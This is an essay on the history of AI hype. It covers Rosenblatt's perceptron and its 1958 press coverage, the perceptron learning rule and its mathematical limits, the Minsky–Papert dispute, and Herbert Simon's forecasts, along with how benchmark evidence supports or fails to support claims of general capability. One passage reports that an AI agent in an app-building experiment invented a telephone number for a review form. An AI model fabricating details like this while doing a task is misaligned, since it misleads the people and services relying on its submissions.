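# Early neural-network hype, Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction and the gap between demonstrated and general capability

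## What a demonstration can and cannot show

An artificial neural network is a program (or, in a few early cases, a purpose-built machine) that learns a task from examples. Since the United States Navy presented Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron to the press in 1958, researchers, funders and newspapers have repeatedly announced neural-network results as steps towards machines with human abilities. Over the same decades, prominent researchers predicted when such machines would arrive, and several of those dates passed without them. In the best-known forecast, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People still cite this history, usually as a reason to discount the latest claim about current systems. Whether it is a good reason depends on what each demonstration established at the time.

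### Networks that learn and programs that follow rules

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the units to nerve cells and the weights to the effects of the synapses between them. In a common layout, signals enter at input units, pass through "hidden" units and leave at output units. Each hidden or output unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the products and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. In a network that sorts photographs, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel, with one output for each category.

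Such a network learns by finding weights that produce the right outputs, without anyone writing in a description of a house or a cat. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the procedure for photographs of houses, cars, people and pets. The developers first collect a large set of photographs and label each with its category. The network takes in one photograph and produces a score for every category. Before training, the correct category is unlikely to get the highest score. A formula measures the distance between these scores and the desired ones, and the training procedure adjusts each weight slightly to reduce this error. The process repeats for each photograph in the set, often many times over. The result is a very long list of numbers, from which a reader normally cannot tell which features of the photographs the output depends on.

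In symbolic AI, by contrast, people design both the symbolic expressions that hold the knowledge and the rules of inference that operate on them, according to Bengio, LeCun and Hinton in *Deep Learning for AI*. For example, a programmer might give a medical diagnosis program the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis." The program reaches its conclusions by chaining such rules and searching through the possibilities.

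Simon worked in symbolic AI, so his forecast was not about neural networks. But the two histories belong together because both approaches were called artificial intelligence and drew on much the same public money, and claims about both relied on the same doubtful inference from success at a few chosen tasks to ability at tasks in general. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the shared name to the proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, which listed neural networks alongside programming languages and "self-improvement" by machines. She says the name was a marketing term from the start, and attributes the later "AI winters", the periods when funding dried up, to researchers who had promised too much.

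### Test sets and baselines

A network with enough weights can get its training examples right by, in effect, memorising them, so a high score on those examples proves little. Researchers therefore train on only some of the labelled examples and count mistakes on the rest, called the held-out test set. This tests generalisation, which means correct performance on cases that played no part in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the modern practice to DARPA, the American military research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s after its staff had struggled for years to tell whether the projects they funded were making progress.

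A score means little without a baseline, which is the score a trivial method would get on the same test. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation failures in machine learning, gives an example from a benchmark of questions about pictures. For questions that begin "Do you see a...", a program that always answers "yes", without using the picture or the rest of the question, is right 87% of the time. An older method can also serve as a baseline, but researchers need to tune it as carefully as the new one. In recommender systems, a well-tuned older technique beat all the newer methods that researchers compared it with, including neural ones.

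What a held-out score establishes can be put exactly. Take a network *f* and *n* test examples, each an input *xᵢ* with a correct answer *yᵢ*, and let the penalty ℓ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The score gives the average penalty on the test:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

The quantity of interest is the expected penalty on a fresh example (*X*, *Y*) from the same source:

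R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions under which the first number, the held-out score, is a fair estimate of the second. The test examples must be independent of the network, which rules out their use in training. They must also be independent draws from the same source, and there must be enough of them. These conditions do fail in practice. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, about 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training data, and removing them lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. However, Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reusing the same popular test sets produced surprisingly little distortion.

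### A detector that is right 95% of the time

In an invented example, a conservation group trains a network to decide whether a photograph from an automatic camera contains a deer. The held-out test set has 1,000 photographs, 900 with only vegetation and 100 with a deer. The network classifies 950 correctly, and the group announces an accuracy of 95%.

A program that always answered "no deer" would be right on 900 of the 1,000 cases, so the baseline is 90%. The network cuts the number of errors from 100 to 50, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than 95% accuracy suggests on its own. We also can't tell from the accuracy how many deer the network finds, because the 50 errors could be missed deer, false alarms or a mix of both.

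| The 50 mistakes | Deer found | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All are missed deer | 50 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 30 missed deer, 20 false alarms | 70 of 100 | 70 of 90 |
| All are false alarms | 100 of 100 | 100 of 150 |

Every row describes a detector that is 95% accurate. Suppose the middle row is the true one. With 1,000 photographs, chance could shift the measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points either way (a 95% margin). The share of deer found is based on only 100 photographs, so its margin is wider, at about nine points. The group can fairly conclude that, on further photographs from the same cameras in similar conditions, the network will be right roughly 94% to 96% of the time and will find between six and eight of every ten deer.

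Now the group moves the network to a forest where the light and the backgrounds differ, so they can no longer infer its score from the old one. The network might do just as well. But if it had come to depend on something in the old backgrounds, it might find only 40 of 100 deer and report deer in 120 of 900 empty photographs. It would then be right 82% of the time, worse than the program that always answers "no deer".

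The figures would change if deer were more or less common, even if the network treated each kind of photograph as before. If only 10 photographs in 1,000 contained a deer, the network would find about 7 of them and raise about 22 false alarms. Its accuracy would rise to 97.5%, but this would be below the baseline of 99%, and about three in four alarms would be false.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real case similar to this example. The researchers used 57,868 photographs from 20 wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained networks on photographs from ten of the cameras, then tested them on photographs from other days at those cameras and from nine cameras not used in training. A network that identified the species in each photograph, or labeled the frame empty, was wrong on 20.83% of photographs from the familiar cameras and 41.08%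 from the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap.

Scores fell far less at new cameras for networks that only had to locate an animal, not name it. On a 100-point measure that rewards finding animals and penalises false alarms, they fell from about 77 to about 71, and the gap nearly closed when the networks could use the short burst of frames that each camera takes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* is therefore evidence that networks carry over to new places better on some tasks than on others. A year later, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) described a detector that could find even animals of species absent from its training data. Scores at the original cameras could not have predicted these results.

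### Three inferences

A demonstrated capability is what a system did on stated tasks under stated conditions. A general capability is reliable performance across all the tasks and conditions that a claim covers. How much generality a claim needs therefore depends on its wording. Claiming that a system "understands images" requires far more than claiming that it "finds deer at these cameras". Authors often word such claims loosely, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that most papers whose argument depends on "generality" never define it.

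Announcements tend to combine three separate inferences: from the examples shown to new examples of the same kind, from one task to other tasks, and from ability in a test to doing a whole job reliably. A held-out test set supports the first inference, within the conditions already given, but it cannot reveal a quirk shared by the training and test examples. Liao and colleagues describe networks that appeared to diagnose collapsed lungs from X-rays. Most of the positive training images also showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and the networks had learned to detect the drain. When researchers filtered out those images, performance on clinically relevant cases fell by over 20%. The networks could do well on a test drawn from the same images but still perform poorly on patients who had not yet been diagnosed, the cases that mattered most.

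The evidence is mixed on whether a neural network's success at one task predicts success at others. The inference is tempting because it works so well for people. Someone who can pick out a deer can also pick out a dog, and can probably describe both. Among networks, a design called ResNet improved results on both the large image benchmark ImageNet and another image benchmark. But when networks trained on ImageNet were adapted to chest X-rays, a better ImageNet score did not make a better X-ray score likely. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object for this kind of reason to treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to flexible, general AI.

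Language models make general capability harder to judge because a single text-producing network attempts many tasks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings agreed as closely between tests of differently named capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between tests of the same one. The paper interprets this as a sign that the tests may not measure distinct things. The result could also support a more favourable reading, that a model which does well on one such test tends to do well on the rest, in which case a single score carries some information about other tasks. That would hold only for tasks that resemble the tests. Rankings also only compare models with one another, so they do not establish that even the best model can do a task nobody has tried.

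Jobs also include much that benchmarks leave out, because benchmark tasks must be precisely specified and easy to score. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes a remark by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that a lawyer does not spend the day answering bar exam questions. Reliability matters as well. When Beery and colleagues required their animal detectors to catch 95% of the animals, only about 1% of the alarms were correct. A biologist who needs a nearly complete count would still have to look through a very large number of empty frames.

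One way to study this step is to give a system the whole job. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set an AI agent, a language model that can operate a computer, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, which came when it lost track of where certain credentials were stored. It also invented a telephone number for Apple's review form. The run cost about $1,000. Development took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A single success shows that the job is feasible for such a system but, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

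They also stress that benchmarks can *understate* ability, for instance when an agent fails because a website requires it to prove that it is human. The psychologist Chaz Firestone makes a broader version of this argument in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), which separates what a system knows from what it manages to show. Infants drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they have the knowledge but are too clumsy to show it. A machine's failure can have an equally superficial cause. Sceptics who infer a general incapacity from one failure are therefore overgeneralising, as enthusiasts do from one success.

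### Overstating and misdating

Later accounts of AI's history often conflate two kinds of error, overstatement and misdating. Overstating a result means claiming more than the evidence supports, as the conservation group would if it announced that its network "recognises wildlife". Hype can usefully be defined as public overstatement. Misdating means being wrong about when a future ability will arrive. Anyone with access to the system and some fresh examples can expose an overstatement within days, because it concerns the present. Checking a predicted date can take decades, and the date can turn out to be too late as well as too early.

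Overstating a result encourages people to predict success too early. Someone who mistakes a good score on one set of photographs for vision in general will think that little work remains. But either error can occur without the other. In 1966, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT gave a group of students the project of building "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. They had no result to overstate. Their schedule was wrong, but that is little evidence that the goal was unattainable, since programs now do much of what the project aimed at. An announcement can also badly misdescribe the machine being demonstrated and still be right about what its successors will do fifty years later.

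A predicted date also can't be checked until the forecaster says what is supposed to arrive. "Human-level machine intelligence" usually means machines that do all or nearly all tasks at least as well as people. Some forecasters count only mental work, while others include physical labour, and some also require the machine to be cheaper than a person. Two people who name the same year may therefore be predicting quite different things, and how accurate that year turns out to be can depend heavily on the definition.

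## The perceptron: the 1958 announcement and the limits found by 1969

Frank Rosenblatt, a research psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, proposed designing a machine that could learn to recognise things, in order to find out how a brain does it. He called the machine a perceptron. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research (ONR) began to support the work in July 1957. On 7 July 1958, Rosenblatt and ONR presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* gives the location as the offices of the US Weather Bureau.

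At that point nobody had built a perceptron. Rosenblatt simulated one on the bureau's IBM 704, a general-purpose computer that cost two million dollars. The computer received cards marked on either the left or the right, and after about 50 trials it gave one response to the left-marked cards and another to the right-marked ones. This was a very modest feat of recognition, but the result was interesting because the program had changed its own internal settings in response to the cards.

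### Who claimed what

The most famous sentence about the perceptron comes from a wire-service report that the *New York Times* printed the next day, which Olazaran (1991) quotes at length in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. According to the report, the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer which it expected would be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The report attributed this expectation to the Navy, but named no source for its prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech from one language to another.

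A longer article in the *Times* of 13 July did name Rosenblatt, and it reported a test result. The 704 had seen 100 squares placed at random on the left or right of a field, and had identified the correct side for 97 of them. Guessing would have got about 50 right, so the program had clearly learned something. Rosenblatt added that it had learned the difference after only 30 to 40 squares, almost as a child does. Readers could not tell whether the 100 squares included the ones used for training. The article also credited Rosenblatt with the forecast about recognising people and calling out their names. He said that print, handwriting and spoken commands were within the machine's reach, and that translation was one further, difficult step away.

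Rosenblatt (1958) made his own case that summer in *Research Trends*, the laboratory's bulletin. He opened by stating that the world was about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". This claimed much more than the ability to sort cards, and the evidence for it was thin. He described two designs. In the simpler one, an experimenter had to force the right response during training, and if left alone the machine drifted into giving the same response to everything. In the other, the strength a unit gained through activity faded over time. He wrote that he had recently found a proof that a machine of the second kind would divide any environment into meaningful classes by itself. He reported completed simulations of the simpler design, but the program to investigate the self-organising one was still running.

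The accuracies in the article are also predictions. For a perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, with 100 internal units assigned to each response, Rosenblatt calculated a 92% chance of a correct response to a figure from its training set and an 85% chance for a new one. With unlimited training, both would settle at 88.7%. He wrote that simulations had confirmed all the theory's main predictions, but he printed no measured scores beside the calculated ones.

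Rosenblatt overstated what he had, but he was more careful about timing. He set almost no dates, so he got few wrong. He wrote that nobody should expect practical applications in the immediate future, and that the next stage might take two years or ten. The cost of each internal unit, he wrote, would first have to fall to a few percent of what it was.

The claims about walking, self-reproduction and consciousness do not appear in Rosenblatt's article, and the wire report attributes them to the Navy. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*, a chapter in an online history of AI, notes that writers still disagree on whether the words came from Rosenblatt, a Navy spokesman or the reporter. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at ONR and took part in the press event, later told Olazaran that the office had welcomed the publicity because a government body needs press releases to keep public support.

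In *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt placed an automatic translator "one stage beyond" what the perceptron seemed able to attain. The *Times* had attributed nearly the same claim to him on 13 July, so it seems to have reported him fairly on translation. He also proposed machines that would write abstracts of library documents, land aircraft and describe new environments from a spacecraft. In 1959 he wrote that, for the first time, there was a machine "capable of having original ideas". When the *New Yorker* asked him what a perceptron could not do, he named love, hope and despair, in an exchange that *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025) reprints.

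By 1962 Rosenblatt was complaining that the popular press had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and singled out an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. Dobson and Mosteirin think it is unclear exactly who oversold the machine, although they also call him its chief publicist. His complaint about the headlines is fair. But he himself published the claim that a machine would soon make sense of its surroundings without being taught, which went further beyond the evidence than anything the *Times* attributed to him on 13 July.

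### The learning rule

A perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to light at points on a field that Rosenblatt called a retina. They send signals through fixed, usually random connections to association units, which in turn signal one or more response units. Only the connections into the response units have adjustable weights, which is why people call the machine a single-layer network even though it has two sets of connections. A response unit fires if the weighted sum of its incoming signals reaches a threshold.

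Rosenblatt's 1958 scheme strengthened whichever units had been active. The procedure that textbooks now call the perceptron rule dates from 1960. A trainer compares each response with the correct one, and the weights change only if the response is wrong. If the unit should have fired and did not, every active connection gains a fixed amount of weight. If it fired when it should not have, each loses that amount. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford independently developed a related rule the same year.

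The left/right task gives the smallest useful example. This is an illustration of the rule and not a reconstruction of the program that ran in Washington. Let *x₁* be 1 if the card has a mark on the left and 0 otherwise, and let *x₂* do the same for the right. The unit computes

*s* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*

A positive *s* means "left" and a negative *s* means "right". An *s* of zero gives no answer and counts as a mistake. Let *y* be +1 for a left-hand card and −1 for a right-hand one. After each mistake, the rule replaces the weights **w** = (*w₁*, *w₂*) with **w** + *y***x**.

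| Card | Inputs | Sum | Outcome | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | 0 | Mistake: add the inputs | (1, 0) |
| Right | (0, 1) | 0 | Mistake: subtract the inputs | (1, −1) |
| Left | (1, 0) | 1 | Correct | (1, −1) |
| Right | (0, 1) | −1 | Correct | (1, −1) |

Starting from zero weights, two corrections are enough, and the unit makes no further mistakes.

This version is easier than the 704's task because each input represents a whole side of the card. On a field of many points, a square on the left might cover any of hundreds of combinations of points, but weights that work are still easy to write down. If every point in the left half has a weight of +1 and every point in the right half has a weight of −1, any square that stays within one half produces a sum with the right sign.

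Those weights would work equally well for triangles or ink blots. Olazaran makes this point about the Washington demonstration, in which the perceptron separated left from right without recognising the squares as squares. It responded to how far two figures overlapped on the retina. Olazaran argues that it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if they had been placed at random.

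Olazaran's verdict is provably right for a unit that takes its signals directly from the points. Suppose the square and the triangle cover the same number of points, and each can appear anywhere on a field whose edges wrap round. Over all positions, both figures cover every point equally often, so the unit's sums for the square add up to the same total as its sums for the triangle. Every square therefore cannot reach the threshold while every triangle falls short of it. The verdict may be too strong for a perceptron with many association units, which respond to combinations of points. Rosenblatt's predicted 85% for new squares and circles depended on these units. The demonstration gave no evidence either way, because it did not test whether the machine could distinguish shapes.

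### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Rosenblatt also had a theorem that if some setting of the weights classifies the examples correctly, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of the examples, as long as each example keeps coming back. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became the perceptron's leading critic, later recalled that he had not believed this at first and that it turned out to be correct.

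The condition has a geometrical name, linear separability. With two inputs, each example is a point on a sheet of paper, and the two classes are linearly separable if a straight line can divide them. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions. The mathematician Albert Novikoff published a tighter proof in 1962, and the result usually now comes with a limit on the number of mistakes. Let *R* be the length of the longest input vector. Suppose that some vector **u** of length 1 classifies every example correctly with room to spare, so that *y*(**u**·**x**) ≥ *γ* for all of them, where *γ* is a positive number called the margin. Then, starting from zero weights,

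number of mistakes ≤ (*R*/*γ*)²

The proof is short. Each correction adds *y***x** to the weights, which raises **u**·**w** by at least *γ*, so after *k* corrections **u**·**w** is at least *kγ*. Each correction also raises the squared length of **w** by at most *R*², because corrections occur only when *y*(**w**·**x**) is zero or negative, so the cross term in the expanded square is never positive. After *k* corrections, the length of **w** is therefore at most *R*√*k*. Since **u** has length 1, **u**·**w** cannot exceed the length of **w**, so *kγ* ≤ *R*√*k*, which gives *k* ≤ (*R*/*γ*)².

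In the card example both inputs have length 1, so *R* = 1. The best dividing direction is **u** = (1, −1)/√2, with a margin of 1/√2. The bound is therefore 2, which matches the number of corrections in the table.

A narrow margin makes the guarantee much weaker. With *R* = 1 and *γ* = 0.01, the bound allows 10,000 mistakes. The theorem covers only the training examples, so it does not guarantee generalisation. If no straight boundary divides the classes, the theorem does not apply and the rule never stops making corrections.

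### The Mark I

The Cornell laboratory built its physical perceptron, the Mark I, at the end of the 1950s. Charles Wightman and Francis Martin engineered it. The machine had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit could take signals from up to 40 sensors. The wiring between them was deliberately random because Rosenblatt wanted to show that such a machine, like a brain as he understood it, did not need a precise circuit plan. Electric motors turned the dials that stored the weights. The apparatus filled a room, and Olazaran points out that a machine built this way with thousands of weights would have been too large to be practical.

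In June 1960 the Navy announced that the Mark I could identify letters of the alphabet. An operator put a letter in front of the photoelectric "eye" and forced the right response if the machine got it wrong. The eight response units had two states each, enough for 256 different labels, and five of them would have covered the 26 letters. The number of units doesn't show how well the machine performed, and KubeDojo rightly warns that a Navy press release is not a table of laboratory results. The announcement concerned identifying a restricted set of patterns after training, which is far less than being able to read.

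In 1958, newspapers described a future machine that would recognise people and call out their names. Some footage from the mid-1960s shows a much simpler task, in which the machine chooses between two labels for prepared slides and a person corrects each answer. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison Was a Woman* describes a researcher who projects slides of faces and works two switches, one marked "man / woman" and the other "wrong / right". The machine classifies the Beatle George Harrison, who had longish hair, as a woman, and the researcher marks the answer wrong. The overall error rate cannot be judged from this one mistake. The Cornell computer scientist Kilian Weinberger told the magazine that the machine in effect imitated a single neuron, which he considered impressive for the hardware of the time.

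### A task that one unit cannot do

Suppose the cards can now carry a mark on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither, and the unit should fire only if exactly one side has a mark. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. Let the unit fire when *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* reaches a threshold *θ*. To get all four cards right, the weights and the threshold have to satisfy four inequalities:

- No mark, so the unit must not fire: 0 < *θ*
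- Left mark only, so it must fire: *w₁* ≥ *θ*
- Right mark only, so it must fire: *w₂* ≥ *θ*
- Both marks, so it must not fire: *w₁* + *w₂* < *θ*

Adding the two conditions for a single mark gives *w₁* + *w₂* ≥ 2*θ*. Because *θ* is positive, *w₁* + *w₂* must be greater than *θ*, which contradicts the condition for two marks. No choice of weights satisfies all the conditions, so more training or a better learning rule cannot help.

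Rosenblatt's full machine could compute exclusive-or if its random wiring included a suitable association unit, although popular histories often present exclusive-or as the discovery that finished the perceptron. Suppose one association unit copies the left sensor, another copies the right, and a third fires only when both sensors are active. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a response threshold of 1, the sums for the four cards are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. The difficulty is that a person or a lucky accident of wiring has to supply the third unit, which raises the question of how much the association units would have to supply with 400 sensors instead of two.

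### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had known Rosenblatt since they attended the Bronx High School of Science, and the two argued in public at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1963 Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who had studied learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva, joined Minsky at MIT. At about that time they began the mathematical study published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. They measured each machine by its order, the largest number of retinal points that feed any one association unit. A low-order perceptron is attractive because it classifies a whole picture by combining many simple computations, each on only a few points. Minsky and Papert asked which classifications a machine can make that way.

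One result is that a perceptron can compute parity, whether the number of lit points is odd or even, only if at least one association unit takes signals from the entire retina. Exclusive-or is the case with two points. Suppose the retina has *n* points and no association unit takes signals from more than *k* of them. Rearranging the points does not change how many are lit, so if the machine always answers correctly, the response unit's sum averaged over all rearrangements must also fall on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on *m*, the number of lit points, and it is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*, because no association unit can respond to a combination of more than *k* points. To separate odd from even, the polynomial has to cross the threshold between *m* = 0 and *m* = 1, between 1 and 2, and so on up to *n*. That makes *n* crossings, which requires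 a polynomial of degree at least *n*, so *k* cannot be smaller than *n*.

Each association unit in the Mark I had at most 40 connections, so no amount of training could teach the machine to tell whether the number of active points in a set of more than 40 was odd or even. A unit connected to all 400 sensors could solve the problem, but it would be doing by itself the work the machine was supposed to divide among many units.

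Connectedness was a more telling example than counting dots, which few people would want a machine to do. A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. Four figures are enough to prove that a machine cannot detect this if each of its association units covers only a small patch of the retina. Each figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At the left end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and another upright does the same at the right end. If both uprights go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar is loose. If one goes up and the other goes down, the figure is in one piece.

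No association unit covers both ends, so moving the left upright changes the total by the same amount whichever way the right one points. Write *S* for the response unit's sum, with T or B for the position of each upright. It follows that

*S*(TB) + *S*(BT) = *S*(TT) + *S*(BB)

The figures TB and BT are in one piece, so their sums must each reach *θ* and total at least 2*θ*. The other two figures are broken, so their sums must each fall below *θ* and total less than 2*θ*. The two totals therefore cannot be equal, and the machine must get at least one figure wrong. The contradiction is the same as in exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two sides of the card. Minsky and Papert also proved that, even when association units can have connections from anywhere on the retina, no fixed order is enough for connectedness, and the order needed rises as the retina grows.

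Both results still stand, and they hold for every perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights. A machine can nevertheless sort typed letters without being able to judge connectedness in general, and even a person has to trace a tangled line to find out whether it is in one piece. The theorems ended the hope that a single adjustable layer, given enough simple units, could handle any visual question. Minsky and Papert also concluded that perceptrons worked well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly as tasks got harder. This conclusion matched the experience of many groups, but it summarized other people's experiments and was not a theorem.

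The proofs did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that such networks could compute exclusive-or, parity and any other logical function if someone set the weights by hand, but they had no dependable way to train them. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject this. Rosenblatt had been working on the problem for years. Dobson and Mosteirin point out that he sketched a method of "back-propagating" errors through the layers in 1962, and a collection of his group's research that Rosenblatt (1963) edited opens with a study of convergence in four-layer perceptrons by the mathematician Harry Kesten. None of this work produced a practical training method, and such a method came into general use only in the 1980s. Doubts about many-layered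 networks were reasonable in 1969, but anyone who cited the book as proof that they could not learn went beyond the evidence, as the newspapers had in 1958 when they exaggerated what the perceptron could do.

### Did the book end the funding?

Symbolic AI research continued after *Perceptrons* was published, so the book cannot have led to an "AI winter" of a decade and a half without AI research, a version of the story recorded in Triple Ampersand (2020). The usual version is narrower and deserves more attention. It holds that two champions of symbolic AI proved that neural networks could not work, and that funding then disappeared.

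Minsky and Papert wanted to influence where the money went. Minsky told Olazaran that they set out to work out the theory when neural-network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, competing for money from the military agency DARPA. But he admitted that there was some hostility behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought funding and effort were being wasted on misleading applications. He defended the book by saying it had proved much less than people later read into it.

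It is less certain whether *Perceptrons* had the effect Minsky and Papert hoped for, because the decline in neural-network research seems to have begun before the book was published. Minsky remembered people getting worried by 1965. A neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built a series of machines called Minos, had moved on to Shakey, a robot controlled by symbolic programs, before the book came out. The group's leader, Charles Rosen, still held Minsky responsible and told Olazaran that he had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". The timing is evidence against the book as the cause, but it doesn't rule out Minsky and Papert's influence, since Minsky had been making his case at conferences for years.

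Symbolic AI also had more funding, for reasons that had little to do with theorems. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), most federal support for AI in the United States came from DARPA and other parts of the defence establishment. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites Marvin Denicoff, director of information sciences at ONR, on how small his office's support for Rosenblatt was compared with DARPA's backing of symbolic AI. ONR and the Air Force had also paid for Minsky's early work at MIT, as *Communications of the ACM* notes, so the agencies were not neatly divided between the two approaches. Still, if the largest funder had already chosen symbolic AI, *Perceptrons* gave it a reason to keep to that choice.

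In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the official history was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, whose proponents needed to justify their position and their share of the resources. According to that history, Minsky and Papert had shown that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran finds that specialists had interpreted the same results in several ways, and that people rewrote the official history after the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s.

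Olazaran's case is persuasive about the verdict on many-layered networks, where the field treated a hunch in the book as a finding. It is weaker as a general account. In his 1991 thesis, he argues that one side's technical superiority always results from the settlement of a controversy and so can never cause it. The parity theorem does not fit this claim, because it would have been just as true if Rosenblatt had won every grant he applied for. The lack of a working method for training several layers was also a real obstacle, whoever controlled the funds. The book most likely contributed to a retreat that poor results and funders' preferences had already started.

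The retreat also shaped how people remembered the episode. Widrow's group at Stanford had named its artificial neuron "adaline", for "adaptive linear neuron", but changed "neuron" to "element" after the crisis. Rosenblatt had spent much of his last years on other problems, including the transfer of memories between rats and the detection of planets, and he died in a sailing accident in 1971. Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, one of the first, gave him about two pages and quoted an unnamed scientist who called him "a press agent's dream". Dobson and Mosteirin trace her dismissive view to her sources, who came mostly from symbolic AI and included Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

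## Herbert Simon's predictions of 1957 to 1965

On 14 November 1957, about eight months before the Navy presented the perceptron to the press, Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner talk in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members apply mathematics to planning and management. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published text of the talk, which Simon prepared with Allen Newell, his collaborator at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation. It contains four predictions with a ten-year deadline. Within three years, Simon had also written the sentence about machines doing any work that a man can do. He had better evidence than Rosenblatt, because he and his colleagues already had a program that did something most people find difficult.

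### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems came from an early chapter about statements built with words such as "not", "or" and "implies". *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) compared the theorems' difficulty to that of high-school geometry problems.

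A proof of this kind is a chain of statements. Each one is an axiom, an earlier theorem or something that follows from the statements before it. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal but give no hint about which are useful, and a program that tried legal steps at random would almost always run out of time. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, using four methods in a fixed order:

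- Substitution: find a known theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its letters.
- Detachment: find a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B is the target, and try to prove A.
- Forward chaining: if the target is "a implies c", find a known theorem "a implies b" and try to prove "b implies c".
- Backward chaining: for the same target, find a known theorem "b implies c" and try to prove "a implies b".

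Newell and colleagues illustrate the search with the statement "p implies p". Substitution failed because the program had no sufficiently similar theorem. Detachment required proving "p" by itself, which is impossible because "p" could be any statement, true or false. Chaining worked because the program already had the theorem "p implies (p or p)" and only needed "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom.

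A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing an answer. One of the program's heuristics was a quick test of whether two expressions had a similar shape. Because of this test, the program tried substitution with only about a tenth of the theorems in its memory.

The researchers gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order and let it use each theorem it proved to prove later ones. It proved 38 (73%). About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The order mattered a great deal. The program proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, failed without them, and took fifteen minutes with just one of them as a hint. Newell and colleagues noted that hints and stepping stones help people in the same way.

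The program found a new proof of a known theorem, 2.85, that was better than the one in the book, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Newell and Simon also submitted a paper with the Logic Theorist as a co-author to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

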